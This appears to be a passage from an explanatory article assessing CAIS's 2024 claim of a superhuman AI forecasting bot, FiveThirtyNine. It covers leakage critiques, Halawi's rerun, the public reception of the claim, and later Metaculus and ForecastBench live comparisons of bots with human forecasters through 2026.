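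Even if every archived article is unaltered, search rankings can reveal later events. If Israel attacks Iran, people are more likely to read and link to old articles that predicted it, and a search engine may then put those articles first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could only hypothesize that later events had caused some of these rankings. Checking each article's date would not solve the problem, since the articles really are old. They suggest using a search system that uses no information about later events, although it might find worse articles.

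The choice of questions can also give away answers, because the test includes only questions that have already been settled. If testers in 2025 ask whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100, a forecaster who knows the test date can infer that the answer is no, since "yes" could not be settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's earlier dataset had settled early and needed no forecasting for this reason. They did not report the same analysis for CAIS's 177 questions.

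The bot may also have used human forecasts. Phan and colleagues described the crowd's probabilities as "arrived at independently", but news articles sometimes quote betting odds, and a language model's training data can include pages from forecasting sites. Using forecasts that were public at the time is not leakage, but it would make a tie with the crowd less impressive. It would also be a problem for Hendrycks's prediction that bots will automate the markets, because a bot that depends on human forecasts cannot replace the people making them.

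None of this proves that leakage raised FiveThirtyNine's score. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated AI forecasters' results. They argue that the results are hard to trust because shortcuts were available. They recommend testing on the most recent questions possible, ideally live ones.

### Halawi's rerun

Halawi ran CAIS's code, with the same models, prompts and article search, on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Answering 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge, scores 0.25, so the bot's score was about halfway between that and the crowd's.

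The crowd did worse on Halawi's questions than on CAIS's, so Halawi's set was probably harder, and the bot's scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The gap between bot and crowd is more informative, and at 0.054 in the rerun it was more than ten times the 0.0047 in CAIS's test before Platt scaling. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the average gap would be only about 0.011 if the difference between the bot's and the crowd's scores typically varied by about 0.2 from question to question.

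Halawi published the result in an informal thread, and one forum commenter wanted someone else to review the method or repeat the experiment before trusting such a bad score. Another thought 0.195 was not so bad, since Manifold describes its own score of 0.17 as very good. A third replied that 0.195 should be compared with the crowd's 0.141 on the same questions.

Halawi had helped build a competing system, so he was not a disinterested critic. But that system's results make the rerun more believable. Astral Codex Ten described the system as a complicated tower of prompts, APIs and fine-tuning, yet it still did worse than the crowd, scoring 0.179 to the crowd's 0.149, according to FutureSearch. FiveThirtyNine had a newer language model but a much simpler design, so it would have been surprising if it had fully matched the crowd.

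The rerun does not show why the gap grew. GPT-4o was less likely to know the outcomes of questions that opened after November 2023, so a wider gap would fit the suspicion that its training had helped it in the original test. But harder questions also leave more room for a good forecaster to pull ahead, which could explain part of the difference. Halawi used the same article search as CAIS, so any leakage through old web pages could have helped the bot in the rerun too. If it did, the bot's score without that help would be worse than 0.195.

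## How the claim was received, and what later live tests showed

### The first two weeks

Most people who heard that CAIS had built a superhuman forecaster probably heard it from Hendrycks's widely viewed post on X. Two well-known AI safety accounts repeated the claim uncritically. Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen co-writes, quoted the post, including the line about automating prediction markets. It added links but no comment.

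The claim received little press coverage. The Decoder, a news site about AI, repeated CAIS's list of limitations but quoted no outside expert. It also overstated the result, writing that the bot "surpasses groups of human forecasters" based on a 0.7-point gap in accuracy, when CAIS had mostly claimed a tie with the crowd.

Readers were much more skeptical on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where the team had posted the announcement. On LessWrong, the reader who had gone through CAIS's code offered to bet that the bot would do worse on live questions than advertised. Another complained that the team had cited its own earlier work but hadn't compared the bot to FutureSearch's, which this reader considered the best available. On the EA Forum, one commenter applauded the project but thought the opening paragraphs of *AI forecasting bots incoming* "massively overstate" the bot's ability, and another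 called the release "a hype-driven approach to research". One reader asked whether all 177 test questions were about Israel attacking Iran, because the team had described the test so briefly.

One LessWrong commenter predicted that the public would react badly if social media sites added bots like this in their current state, partly because it was so easy to get bad forecasts from them. The commenter also thought that a bot's probabilities would be hard to justify. People can defend a prediction market by citing its incentives and track record, but they can defend a new bot only by citing its makers' tests, which were in dispute in this case.

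A LessWrong user opened a market on Manifold on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with CAIS's claim before 2025. Traders soon became confident the answer was yes, according to a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Their confidence is weak evidence about the bot, because a paper can have substantive issues and still describe a fairly good forecaster. The discussion under the market was more useful, since some of the team's explanations appeared only there.

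FutureSearch published its critique on 12 September, three days after the date on CAIS's announcement. It counted CAIS's report among four misleading papers on AI forecasting that year. It thought Halawi's paper was by far the best of them, but objected to how people would read its title and conclusions. When Marginal Revolution posted that paper's abstract, for example, one reader responded that human forecasters were "a pretty low bar" anyway.

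Alexander covered the dispute on Astral Codex Ten on 16 September, under the heading "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet". "Superintelligent" was a stronger word than CAIS had used, but his criticisms didn't depend on it. He cited the forum findings and his own discouraging trials, and complained that researchers in this field had "invented finicky definitions" of above-human performance that even mediocre AIs could meet. He still told readers to try the bot, and Zvi's newsletter had been fairly complimentary too. Both views are compatible with the main criticism, because a bot can be useful even if its forecasts are less accurate than a crowd's.

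### Whether CAIS went public too early

The user who had opened the Manifold market was "really annoyed" by Hendrycks's post and expected it to damage both his reputation and that of AI safety. The user argued that people who ask the world to be careful about AI will look like charlatans if they are careless with their own claims, and thought Hendrycks had had plenty of opportunity to take the post down once doubts emerged. Another commenter argued that peer review would have stopped the paper from reaching the public.

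The computational physicist who tested the demo similarly complained that CAIS's report was four pages long and left readers to find the problems, while an earlier paper had used 37 pages to support less impressive claims. The physicist also wondered whether CAIS was equally sloppy elsewhere. One commenter appreciated the physicist's analysis but found it unnecessarily harsh in places.

The main defense of Hendrycks on LessWrong was about timing. One commenter agreed that he should issue some sort of retraction if he turned out to be wrong, but thought it unreasonable to demand one within a day, because researchers need time to investigate serious criticism. The commenter considered one to two weeks fair for an initial response. They also thought the episode had gone rather well, because peer review rarely works as quickly as the forums had.

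Within three days, outsiders on the forums had read the code, rerun the bot on new questions and published a long critique. But many people who saw the X post would never have seen this. CAIS could have shown a draft to a few experienced forecasters before posting, which would have taken little effort and probably caught the worst problems.

Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" in replies to several critics in the comments on the Manifold market. He also seems to have said that the bot would be judged by its impact. The physicist retorted that horoscopes would do very well by that standard.

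CAIS does not appear to have published a correction or retraction. In June 2026 the announcement by Phan and colleagues on CAIS's website still called FiveThirtyNine "a superhuman AI forecasting bot". CAIS's later newsletter item *Prophet Arena* was more modest about AI forecasting. It described a live test that uses open questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and reported that most AI forecasters did better than the average human on the market, "but all models are worse than the best humans". The item didn't mention FiveThirtyNine.

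### Metaculus's live tournaments

A Metaculus employee invited Hendrycks, or anyone else, to enter a single-prompt bot in the site's live tournaments, and offered to pay for running the model. The employee doubted that such a bot could compete with the site's forecasters but "would love to be proven wrong". The first tournament had opened on 8 July 2024, two months before CAIS's release, with $30,000 in prizes. CAIS does not appear to have entered.

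Metaculus paid ten Pros to forecast about 100 of the tournament's 300 or so questions. It hid the bots' and the Pros' forecasts from each other and favored questions that were not on other sites, so that a bot could not do well by copying. Metaculus staff sided with Silver in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, written in late September while the tournament was still running, and wrote that AI did not match experienced forecasters. Their assessment was harsher than FutureSearch's view of the same bots.

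Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot's score is

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bot</sub> / *p*<sub>Pros</sub>)

where each *p* is the probability given to whatever actually happened. If the bot says 70%, the Pros say 80% and the event happens, the bot scores −13. If the event doesn't happen, the bot scores +41. Zero is a tie.

Unlike the Brier score, this rule has no limit on how much a forecaster can lose on one question. One bot gave a 1% chance that "Rockstar" by the singer Lisa would win a K-pop award. The song won, and the bot lost 383 points under the related rule used to rank the bots against each other. In late September the bot was 40th on that leaderboard but first in the comparison with the Pros, who hadn't been asked about the award. Metaculus admitted that the results were much noisier than its staff would have guessed.

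According to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, when all the questions had settled, the Pros' median forecast was more accurate than each of the 34 bots that had answered more than half of them, and its lead over 31 of those bots was statistically significant. The best bots also didn't adjust their probabilities enough when the numbers in a question changed, a fault that users had found in FiveThirtyNine.

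The entrant most like FiveThirtyNine was one of Metaculus's own bots, which gave GPT-4o a single prompt and news from the search service Perplexity. In late September it ranked 13th among the bots. It had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, and it rose to sixth when Metaculus reduced the weight of related questions. A simple GPT-4o bot could therefore do respectably among 2024 bots, but it was still well short of the Pros.

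For the main comparison, Metaculus combined the best bots into a team and scored that team against the Pros' combined forecast. The 2024 and 2025 results below are from *AI forecasting in 2026*. The two newer results are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. FutureEval is Metaculus's current name for the series.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
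|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 roughly means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome four-fifths of the probability the Pros gave it. The questions changed every quarter, and the margins of error were around ten points either way, so the bots may not have gotten worse between late 2024 and mid-2025.

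A separate Metaculus leaderboard better indicates how far behind the Pros a bot like FiveThirtyNine would be. It gives models access to current news, averages five forecasts from each without any elaborate software around them, and sets GPT-4o's skill at zero. In May 2026 the Pros scored about 36 points and the best model was about 16 points behind them, so later models had closed a little more than half of GPT-4o's gap to the Pros.

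### Whether AI superforecasters have arrived

By 2026 many forecasters thought that the best bots had caught up, or nearly. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues had claimed that their bot was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111. Like CAIS, they used questions that had already settled. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the bot with market prices. In its review, Metaculus considered their claim the best-supported of its kind, but not conclusive.

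Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that AI superforecasters had arrived, and concluded that the best bots and the best humans were "too close to clearly tell apart". In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Preseen's founder told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch told him it was beating the stock market by 25%. The companies reported these trading profits themselves, without a controlled test, and Alexander allowed that luck might explain some of them.

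FutureSearch had gone from debunking claims of this kind to making one. Dan Schwarz, a co-author of its 2024 critique, supplied an updated graph of bots against superforecasters for Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* The two positions are consistent, because the company had criticized the bots of 2024 and its 2026 system was a very different product. When Alexander asked the system whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, it used several AI agents to research the question, took five minutes, cited 212 sources and charged him $8. FiveThirtyNine had answered questions within seconds, using one prompt and the articles its searches found.

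The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its live benchmark, ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' scores were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

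Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the trademark on the word, was unconvinced. It objected chiefly that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while the new models were answering entirely different questions. The institute has to compare the two groups statistically, using older models that answered some of the same questions as each. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, though they normally do better in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, and said that AI companies had ignored an open invitation to a proper contest.

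Another worry was that models were copying prediction markets. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and forecasting sites, and models on its main leaderboard are given the current market forecast with each of these questions. Bastani and colleagues had themselves found that GPT-4.5's answers were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark that August and found none that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the result is more a reason to doubt that the benchmark can distinguish among the best forecasters than to think humans are still ahead.

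Metaculus's tournaments are harder to dismiss, because the Pros and the bots answer the same new questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reported the spring results in September 2026. In the summer round, published on 1 December, the Pros' lead shrank to 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Those figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be somewhat better. Among individual forecasters, Pros still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

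Some human forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close. At the time, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places.

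If the bots really have matched the Pros, Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years was much too long, and Cowen's shortest guess in July 2024, two years, was about right. CAIS could still have been wrong in September 2024, because its claim was about a particular bot built on GPT-4o, and the systems that now tie with the Pros use far better models and do far more research.

Hendrycks also predicted that bots would soon automate most prediction markets, which has only partly come true. Alexander described 2026 as the year the markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry, with bots among the traders. Preseen's founder told him the company couldn't repeat its success on Kalshi because its AI had already taken most of the easy profits and other people's bots were competing for the rest.
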